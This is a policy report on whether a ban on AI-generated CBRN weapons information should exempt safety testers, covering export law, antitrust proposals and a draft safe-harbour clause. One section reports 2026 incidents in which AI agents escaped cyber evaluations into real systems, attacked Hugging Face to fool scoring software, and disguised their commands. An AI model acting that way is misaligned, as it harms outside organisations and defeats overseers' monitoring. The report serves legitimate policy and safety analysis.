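The case for exempting elicitation has four premises:

1. Society needs to know how much AI models could help someone make a CBRN weapon.
2. Only elicitation shows this, because a refusal reveals little about what a model could do.
3. Without legal protection, the law deters people from eliciting hazardous answers.
4. The extra danger from testing is small, and testers can contain it.

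If all four claims are true, a legislature that bans CBRN outputs should exempt people who elicit them for testing. An exemption is unnecessary if the law does not deter anyone from testing, and it may do more harm than good if testing is very dangerous.

### Whether elicitation is necessary

Measuring a model's risk lets a company put its safeguards where they matter, as Amazon did after its radiological test. A sceptic could argue that measurement is unnecessary even when the stakes are high, because a company could assume that every new model is dangerous and apply its strictest safeguards. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos 5.1, which it treated as having reached CB-1 although it was unsure. But blanket caution can make a model less useful. Biologists found that the filter on Fable 5 blocked nearly all their questions.

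The measurements may also be poor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that a proposed federal framework for advanced AI relies on CBRN evaluation methods that nobody has agreed on. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, would develop them later with the companies it evaluates. If experts cannot agree on what a result means, the result may not justify creating a file of weapons instructions. Evaluators can reply that methods improve with practice, and the study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights was far larger than earlier trials. This supports protecting only well-designed tests.

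Proxy tasks, the main alternative to elicitation, have produced useful evidence without any weapons instructions. However, leading models already do well on many of these harmless tests, so they cannot show whether a model would help a poisoner a little or a lot. Harmless questions also cannot test refusals, because a model has no reason to refuse them. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses that outside researchers have found in released models, including safeguards that fail in less widely used languages. To find such a gap in a weapons filter, somebody has to ask a forbidden question in one of those languages. Elicitation is therefore necessary for testing safeguards and for some close release decisions, but evaluators can often do without it in other cases.

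### Whether the law deters testing

Existing law may already protect CBRN evaluators who act in good faith. Liability under the main US weapons statutes depends on a person's purpose, and no such evaluator is publicly known to have been prosecuted.

This objection is strong for the weapons statutes but weak for export controls, which can penalise an honest mistake. Lawyers are also unsure how far those controls reach. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts murky. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, it is unsettled whether the export statute or its deemed-export rules cover a foreigner's use of a model hosted in America. A company lawyer may have to decide whether to approve a test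 before a court settles the question.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that companies under this pressure might reduce their biosecurity testing, especially if foreign competitors face no such rules, but they do not name a company that has done so. Fear can also distort the tests that go ahead. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard that researchers sometimes study tamer attacks because they are unsure how companies will react, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. If a researcher shared a flaw in a weapons filter only with those contacts, the company would not know to fix it.

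This evidence supports official guidance and an exception to the export rules. It gives less support to a broad criminal exemption under current law, because evaluators' purpose already protects them. If a legislature banned CBRN outputs regardless of purpose, eliciting them in a test would be an offence, and no survey would be needed to show that the law deters evaluators.

### Whether testing adds much danger

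Evaluations produce transcripts and helpful-only models that a thief could use. Supporters of an exemption can answer that the danger existed before the test. If a public chatbot will explain a poison to an evaluator, it will probably explain it to a poisoner, so the transcript only repeats information that was already available. This is a good answer for released models, but it does not work for an unreleased model, a helpful-only version or a transcript that an expert has corrected, because the public could not otherwise get any of these.

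A plotter can also easily use "evaluation" as a pretext, because plotters and testers may type the same questions and software often cannot tell them apart. Just Security reports that when Hugging Face was investigating the July 2026 attack on its systems, it asked an American AI model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's guardrails treated the requests as hacking and blocked them. A model can also mistake an attacker for a tester.

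Much of the value of banning hazardous outputs is that police could act before an attack. Attacks would remain illegal under an exemption, but a suspect who claimed to be testing might delay police. A strict purpose requirement, like the one in the amendment posted by the House Rules Committee, would exclude people who were mostly doing something other than testing. Investigators would still have to work out the purpose from whatever records the suspect had kept. Requiring testers to meet conditions beforehand would make it harder to falsely claim to be testing, though it would somewhat burden honest amateurs.

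Companies could also misuse an exemption for "evaluation". A developer that runs a powerful model without safeguards may be testing it properly or may be careless, and an exemption without further limits would protect both. Undefined terms add to the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the framework it reviewed bases its liability provisions on "severe risk" without defining the phrase. Legislators could limit misuse by exempting only the act of producing the forbidden answer, so that a company would still be liable for any negligence that let its model escape from a test or its transcripts leak.

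### The 2026 incidents in cyber evaluations

Cyber evaluations test whether models can break into computers. The model usually attacks an imitation network and looks for a hidden piece of data called a flag. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations in six of those runs.

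| Model | How it reached a real target | What it did there | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A fictional company in the test shared its name with a real website | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package on a public registry | The package ran on 15 systems, and Claude used credentials from one to get further into a security company | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
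| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | Broke into one company's application by well-known methods | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found none of them until late July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a company that runs tests on this scale cannot rely on serious failures being rare.

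The attack on Hugging Face was much larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents exploited flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. The evaluation organisation METR sent two staff and a contractor to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

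Many of the agents had impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions. The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

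Both companies had a reason for leaving off safeguards that protect their public models. In a later test, OpenAI found that its production setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. An evaluator would have learned much less about the underlying model with that setup in place.

That reason does not excuse the lack of monitoring, because monitoring a model need not change its score. OpenAI did not run its monitors on these tests. In hindsight, it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In late May, one of its teams had also seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. This is good evidence that a law should not excuse everything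 a company does during an evaluation.

The incidents do not apply directly to questions about CBRN weapons. In a cyber evaluation the model runs commands, so it can harm outsiders if its network has an unnoticed opening. A model that answers a question about a nerve agent only produces text. Before the text can hurt anyone, a person has to get it, obtain materials and succeed at the practical work. The evaluator can also ask the question without giving the model any software tools, which removes the routes that these models used. The main remaining risks are that someone steals the answer or passes it on.

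Some CBRN tests, including the long virology tasks, give models tools and so need the same network controls as cyber tests. They may need more controls if the model is helpful-only. Anthropic's cyber models had kept their safety training, and the one that stopped might have continued without it, although three isolated incidents cannot show this.

Stored CBRN files could also leak through an unrelated test. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. If the data had included working weapons instructions, deleting the dataset would not have removed the copies people had already made. Even good records might not reveal such a leak, because agents sometimes disguise their commands. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only on a small scale.

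### Eliciting, storing, sharing, publishing and carrying out

People who argue about whether evaluation should be legal often have different acts in mind. These include eliciting a hazardous answer, storing it, sharing it with a few chosen people, publishing it, and following its instructions with real materials.

Of eliciting, storing and sharing a model's answer, an evaluator can best justify eliciting, since there may be no other way to learn what the model can do. Storing the answer is justified while somebody still has to grade or check it, but the file can be stolen for as long as it exists. Sharing the answer with the developer can make people safer because the developer can repair the weakness, while sharing it with a careless colleague only creates another copy.

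The case for publishing complete instructions is much weaker. Readers can usually judge a study from its methods and scores, and nobody can withdraw instructions once they are public. Carrying out the instructions would show whether they work but could involve possessing an actual weapon or pathogen, which weapons law already restricts. Researchers can often substitute something harmless, as in the laboratory trial where novices produced a common research virus.

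A legislature can therefore protect elicitation without protecting publication. If it instead writes a single exemption for "evaluation activities", a court may have to decide which of these acts the phrase covers.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a man with no scientific training persuades a public chatbot to describe how to make a poison, then says he was red-teaming when the company closes his account. His lack of training should not disqualify him from an exemption, because Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is about people with only a basic technical background, and a filter that an amateur can defeat is a serious problem.

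His conduct after the filter failed is better evidence. If he stopped at the first forbidden answer and reported it, he behaved much as a professional would. But if he told nobody and spent another three hours asking for missing details, he was no longer testing the filter. The Justice Department's test of good faith, which Longpre and colleagues extend from security flaws to AI safety research, would help here. Even then he might have been merely curious, in which case closing his account would be reasonable but imprisoning him would not.

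Training a model on elicited answers is harder to judge, because the same answers can be used for opposite purposes. A company might use them to teach the model to refuse, which is an ordinary safety measure. It might instead train the model to give better answers, and say that it wanted to know what someone who stole the model could achieve with money and expert help. That is a real question about the risk of theft, but to answer it the company would have to build a more dangerous model than the one it started with. An exemption for eliciting answers should not automatically cover this. The company should at least have to show that a cheaper test on a harmless subject would not answer the question.

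The third case is an evaluator who publishes full transcripts because a company has denied that its filter failed. The evaluator has a legitimate grievance, since companies can ignore private reports and other researchers cannot check unpublished results. But the public can learn that the company was wrong without seeing the instructions in the transcripts. The METR investigation suggests a compromise. OpenAI could redact the published report, but Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and stated publicly whether the redactions affected their conclusions. An independent biologist could do the same for a disputed CBRN transcript. If the evaluator publishes the full instructions anyway, good motives are a reason to reduce the penalty but a poor reason to grant immunity.

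In the last case, a tester asks a routine question and gets a new method that is more dangerous than anything public. The tester did the same work as colleagues who got less dangerous results. If legal protection ended whenever an answer was too dangerous, evaluators would have a reason to avoid the most important findings. The law should therefore protect elicitation regardless of the result.

The tester's duties could still change once the model has given the answer. Sending it to ten colleagues for their opinion would be reckless. Deleting it might also be wrong, because a government may need the details to prepare a treatment. The tester may not know whether the method works, and checking it in a laboratory would raise the same doubts as the American biodefence projects that recreated possible threats. The safest course is probably to stop, secure the file and tell one authority that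 can judge it, but an independent researcher may not know of an authority willing to receive such a file.

### Four positions

If a legislature banned CBRN outputs regardless of purpose, four positions on evaluation would differ mainly in who may do what.

| Act | Full exemption | No exemption | Government-only | Conditional safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | Anyone testing in good faith | Nobody | Officials | Testers who meet the conditions |
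| Storing | Anyone testing in good faith | Nobody | Officials, in secure facilities | The same testers, securely and for a limited time |
| Sharing | Good-faith testers, with one another | Nobody | Officials, with cleared staff | The same testers, with approved graders, the developer and the authorities |
| Publishing full instructions | Supporters could disagree | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Carrying out | Only as weapons law allows | Only as weapons law allows | Only as weapons law allows | Only as weapons law allows |

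A full exemption would protect independent researchers as well as large companies, and nobody would have to wait for permission. It would also be the easiest exemption to abuse. OpenAI's 2025 request is partly similar, because Lehane wanted companies to be able to do CBRN testing without individual export licences. But that request covered only export rules and vetted staff, so it does not show that OpenAI supports a full exemption from a ban.

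Having no exemption is defensible while the law still depends on purpose, but it would cause problems for developers under a ban that ignored purpose. California requires the largest developers to manage the risk that their models will give expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and another state could make the most direct test of that risk a crime. Developers might move their testing to a state that allows it, while an individual researcher who couldn't easily relocate would probably give up.

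Restricting elicitation to governments would keep the most dangerous files in secure facilities, where officials could compare the models' answers with classified information. But it would also make the public depend on agencies that can be slow or secretive, and companies would have to wait for officials before they could fully test their own models.

US policy has moved towards government testing without reserving testing for the government. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the June executive order envisages a voluntary preview of certain models for the US government before any other trusted partner sees them. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make federal testing compulsory. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says that the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up its programme, and that companies could face fines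 of at least $1 million a day. But a duty to let the government test a model would not stop others from testing it, so the bill's sponsors do not necessarily hold the government-only position.

The conditional safe harbour has supporters, though for narrower purposes than immunity from a ban. Bloomfield and colleagues want export exceptions for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. They would extend similar exceptions to chemical, radiological and nuclear testing, because companies usually evaluate those risks at the same time as biological ones. Longpre and colleagues also ask AI companies to offer a conditional safe harbour, but it would not protect anyone from prosecution.

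This position handles the hard cases better than the others because it can protect the person who elicits an answer and still penalise the person who publishes it. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into the company's access programmes. A government office could also show favouritism. If it approved only large companies and their usual consultants, independent researchers would be no better off than under a ban with no exemption.

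## Conditions that could limit a safe harbour

Legislators who choose a conditional safe harbour must decide who qualifies, for which purposes and for which acts. They must also decide how evaluators store and record what they elicit, whom they notify, who has to prove what, and how someone loses protection. Most conditions that keep out abusers also burden honest evaluators, and the burden is usually heaviest for people without a legal department. Two American proposals, neither of which has become law, show how drafters have approached these choices.

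### The Latta amendment and the export exception

In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Antitrust law punishes competitors for colluding, so two AI companies may fear that a court will treat sharing information about a dangerous weakness as a conspiracy. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would let them exchange information or assistance on listed AI security risks, including the risk that AI will "substantially facilitate" the development of a CBRN weapon. For example, a company could show a rival a question that got past its biology filter, so that the rival could test its own filter.

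Companies would have to act in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose, such as testing. A company that received information would need reasonable internal controls to limit use of that information for anything else. The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company that was sued would have to prove its good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission.

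On July 23 Latta introduced a revised version as a separate bill, the U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with eight co-sponsors, including Obernolte and Trahan. The House sent it to the Judiciary Committee. Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which keeps the internal controls and the burden of proof but lists theft and distillation by countries such as China ahead of CBRN weapons.

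Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year. According to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers were still circulating proposals for the final defence bill at the start of December, so an exemption could still pass as part of it. The separate bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

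Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), but a broader antitrust waiver has met opposition. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest AI developers. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Koenig (2026). The companies wanted a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, so the criticism applies much less to sharing test results. But a safe harbour for CBRN evaluation could also protect large companies from competition if smaller ones could not afford to meet its conditions.

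The export exception that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would let approved organisations test models with foreign specialists without a licence for each case. They suggest four possible conditions:

- The foreign specialists come from specified low-risk countries.
- The organisation has biosecurity protocols and screens its personnel.
- It keeps its evaluation records for the government to review.
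- It accepts periodic audits.

The two proposals are not fully independent, so their similarities are weak evidence that such conditions work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* discloses that the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, also advised the sponsors on the antitrust bill.

Each proposal also covers only one area of law. If an American company showed a transcript about weaponised anthrax to a rival's British employee, the antitrust exemption would not excuse an unlicensed export, and the export exception would not protect the company from an antitrust claim.

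### What the conditions prevent and what they cost

Limiting protection to approved organisations and screened staff makes it harder for a front like Biopreparat, or a dangerous insider, to use the exemption as cover. Much of the cost of meeting these conditions is fixed, so those who run few tests pay more for each one. If screening, secure storage and an annual audit cost $60,000 a year, a company that ran 500 tests would pay $120 per test, while a researcher who ran three would pay $20,000 per test. A university could reduce this cost by hosting several researchers under a single approval. The effect of limiting protection to low-risk countries is harder to mitigate, since a Brazilian toxicologist cannot improve her chances of qualifying by being careful.

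Any two non-federal entities, including start-ups, can use the Latta amendment without approval. Just Security points out that smaller developers need this most, because they have fewer resources for legal review and do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group through which the largest companies share some information. In place of approval, the amendment relies on a strict purpose test, which should exclude a company that runs joint "safety tests" mainly to learn a rival's methods.

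The June version applies that test to how the companies use the information, so a company could lose protection by later putting properly shared results into a commercial product. The July Senate version applies it to the purpose of the action itself, so later reuse would matter less, although a company that receives information must still use it for a security purpose.

Independent evaluators may struggle to meet any strict purpose test because they often have mixed motives, such as completing a doctoral thesis or winning consultancy clients. A statute could state that ordinary pay and academic publication do not count as separate purposes.

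A list of unprotected acts is an easier condition to comply with. The House Rules Committee text excludes price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price information from protection, even when they are presented as security work. A CBRN statute could similarly exclude publishing complete instructions or carrying them out. Independent researchers could still publish their methods and scores, but could no longer threaten to publish everything if a company ignored them.

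Storage rules, which are meant to prevent leaks, can be flexible or precise. If a rule requires "reasonable" controls, a researcher with a single transcript might comply by keeping it on an encrypted drive in a locked room, but only a court could confirm that. A detailed technical standard would remove the doubt, but it might require equipment that only large laboratories already own.

Record-keeping can conflict with storage security, because auditors need records to find out whether a test was genuine, but a complete archive of evaluations would be valuable to a thief. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest mandatory retention but do not distinguish logs from hazardous outputs. A statute could require evaluators to keep a log of who asked what and who saw the answer, but delete the answer once experts had graded it. Auditors could then no longer check the grading, so a government agency might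 need to keep one sealed copy of the answers for the few tests that determine whether a model is released.

Requiring advance notice prevents people from falsely claiming, once police investigate, that they were running a test. The Latta amendment requires notice only for agreements to delay a model. The government may use the notice only to seek an injunction and must withhold it from the public. Evaluators would need similar limits, because a letter announcing a plan to elicit weapons instructions could otherwise become evidence against its writer. Giving notice takes little effort if it means sending one form to one office. The June text required notice to two agencies, and the Senate version reduced this to one official at the Justice Department.

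Putting the burden of proof on the person who claims protection deters false claims, but the penalty for failing to meet that burden varies. An antitrust defendant that cannot prove its purpose usually loses money, whereas a researcher whose evidence was evenly balanced could go to prison under a criminal ban on CBRN outputs. A legislature could instead require the accused to produce some evidence of testing, after which the prosecution would have to disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. This would lead to fewer convictions of honest researchers with poor records, though some skilful liars would also go free.

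Finally, the statute has to say how people lose protection. Under Latta's June text, companies lose the exemption if the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission "determines" that they are not acting in good faith, which gives officials a great deal of power. The U.S. Senate version lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop even well-meant conduct by showing that it would probably increase the overall risk. This is a useful model for evaluation work because a court could stop an honest but careless tester without punishing anyone.

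People can also lose protection when the law expires. The antitrust bill follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information on cyber threats. ArcaMax reported in June that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal of that law. A large AI company could pause its CBRN tests during such a gap, but a researcher on a one-year grant might have to abandon the project. Continuing to protect tests that began before the expiry date would solve most of this problem.

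### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this report, and no legislature has proposed it. It assumes a criminal law that bans eliciting, storing or sharing hazardous outputs, whatever the purpose.

A safe harbour could exempt people from the ban when they elicit, store or share hazardous outputs for defence, detection or evaluation work that a public agency has contracted. They would have to act in good faith and use the outputs only for that work. They would also have to store the outputs with reasonable security, share them only with people the agency has approved, log who elicited and who saw each output, and delete each one when the work no longer requires it. If they discovered a leak, they would have to tell the agency within 72 hours. The exemption would not cover publishing complete instructions or carrying them out. A person who broke a condition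 would lose protection only for the outputs concerned. If the accused produced some evidence that the exemption applied, the prosecution would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

As in the Latta amendment, "exclusively" allows an insubstantial amount of other use. The table shows how the clause applies as written, with only "contracted" changed to "authorised", and with only "exclusively" changed to "primarily".

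| Case | As written | "Authorised" | "Primarily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor asks a model what its nerve-agent detector would miss | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| The AI company tests an unreleased model on its own initiative | Not protected | Protected if an agency approved the test | Not protected |
| The independent researcher gets one forbidden answer from a public chatbot and stops | Not protected | Protected if an agency approved the test | Not protected |
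| A thief takes a transcript from the contractor's secure server, and the contractor reports it the next day | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A transcript leaks from a folder that the contractor's whole staff could open | Not protected for that transcript | Not protected for that transcript | Not protected for that transcript |
| The contractor tests for a second nerve agent, which an official approved by email but the contract does not cover | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
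| The contractor does the agreed work but puts a quarter of the results into a pesticide sensor | Not protected for those results | Not protected for those results | Protected |

As written, the clause covers the detector contractor but not most evaluators, because they have no contract. It would exclude the AI company even if its test were very important, and the researcher even if they held nothing more dangerous than a partial answer. The company could sign a contract with a government testing office, but the researcher would probably find that much harder.

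Both leaks gave unauthorised people the same text, but the clause treats them differently because of how the contractor behaved in each case. If every leak ended protection, even careful evaluators would have a reason to hide a leak. The contractor with the open folder still has that reason, since reporting the leak would reveal its carelessness. A drafter could bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence, much as the Latta amendment restricts the use of notices.

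Replacing "contracted" with "authorised" would help the most people, because AI companies, researchers, universities and DNA sellers excluded by a contract test could then qualify. But an authorisation is easier to give than a contract. No money has to change hands, and an official could approve work on a second nerve agent in a one-line email that no auditor sees. Approval from a senior body also does not guarantee that work is lawful, since the National Security Council approved Clear Vision despite a legal objection. A drafter could reduce this risk by requiring each authorisation to be in writing, name the project and carry an expiry date.

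Replacing "exclusively" with "primarily" changes only the pesticide case. The contractor then benefits commercially from hazardous outputs that its competitors may not lawfully elicit. This may be tolerable if the results are harmless data on false alarms, but much less so if they describe how a poison spreads. The change would also help an authorised researcher who uses part of the same work in a paid consulting report. It would not protect the work on the second nerve agent, because none of that work falls under the contract.

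That last result depends on judging each output separately. A court that judged the contractor's whole year of work could find that the work was primarily for the contract and protect all of it, including the second agent. The clause therefore needs to specify what a court should judge, as the June and July versions of Latta's text do in different ways.

### Registration, prior authorisation and after-the-fact review

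The clause containing "authorised" requires evaluators to get permission before a test. A legislature could instead let them register and begin at once, or let them begin without telling anyone and judge the test only if a problem arises. The Latta amendment uses after-the-fact review for information sharing. Its treatment of agreements to delay a model resembles registration, because companies must give notice but need not wait for an answer. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the government approve organisations once and then audit them.

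| Procedure | Delay before testing | Main abuse risk | Position of an independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | About a day, if filing a form is enough | A plotter registers a false purpose | Can start quickly, but has to know that the scheme exists |
| Prior authorisation | Weeks or months, unless the approval covers future tests | Officials favour large companies or approve work they should refuse | May wait longer than the test takes |
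| After-the-fact review | None | A plotter claims to have been testing only when caught | Can start at once, but learns whether the test was lawful last |

Antitrust advice can be as slow to arrive as an export licence. According to Just Security, companies often wait months for the antitrust agencies' opinion on a planned collaboration. A large company can plan around such delays, but when a researcher finds a hole in a weapons filter, the company responsible for the filter may close it, or an attacker may use it, before any official replies.

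If a safe harbour relies on after-the-fact review, nobody checks the evaluator's security beforehand, and someone plotting an attack could easily claim to have been running an evaluation. These weaknesses matter less for a test that stops at the first forbidden answer than for one that uses a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Registration is useful even though people can lie on the form, because an investigator can compare the dated plan with what the person later asked the model. Most plotters would probably prefer not to register, since they would have to give the authorities a name and address. The register would need protection because it would list people who hold hazardous files. Researchers who get a hazardous output by accident could not have registered beforehand, so they would need a few days to register afterwards.

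Prior authorisation could also be faster. Bloomfield and colleagues want export officials to offer expedited reviews with guaranteed response times, which would require enough staff. For example, an office with four reviewers who each take two days per application can decide ten applications a week. If 60 arrive at once before a busy period of model releases, the last applicant waits six weeks.

A guarantee also needs a rule for applications that officials fail to decide by the deadline. Automatic approval would let dangerous projects through unread when the office is overloaded, while automatic refusal would let officials block research by doing nothing. A legislature could limit automatic approval to tests that stop at the AI system's first forbidden answer, and require a signed decision before anyone elicits complete instructions from it.
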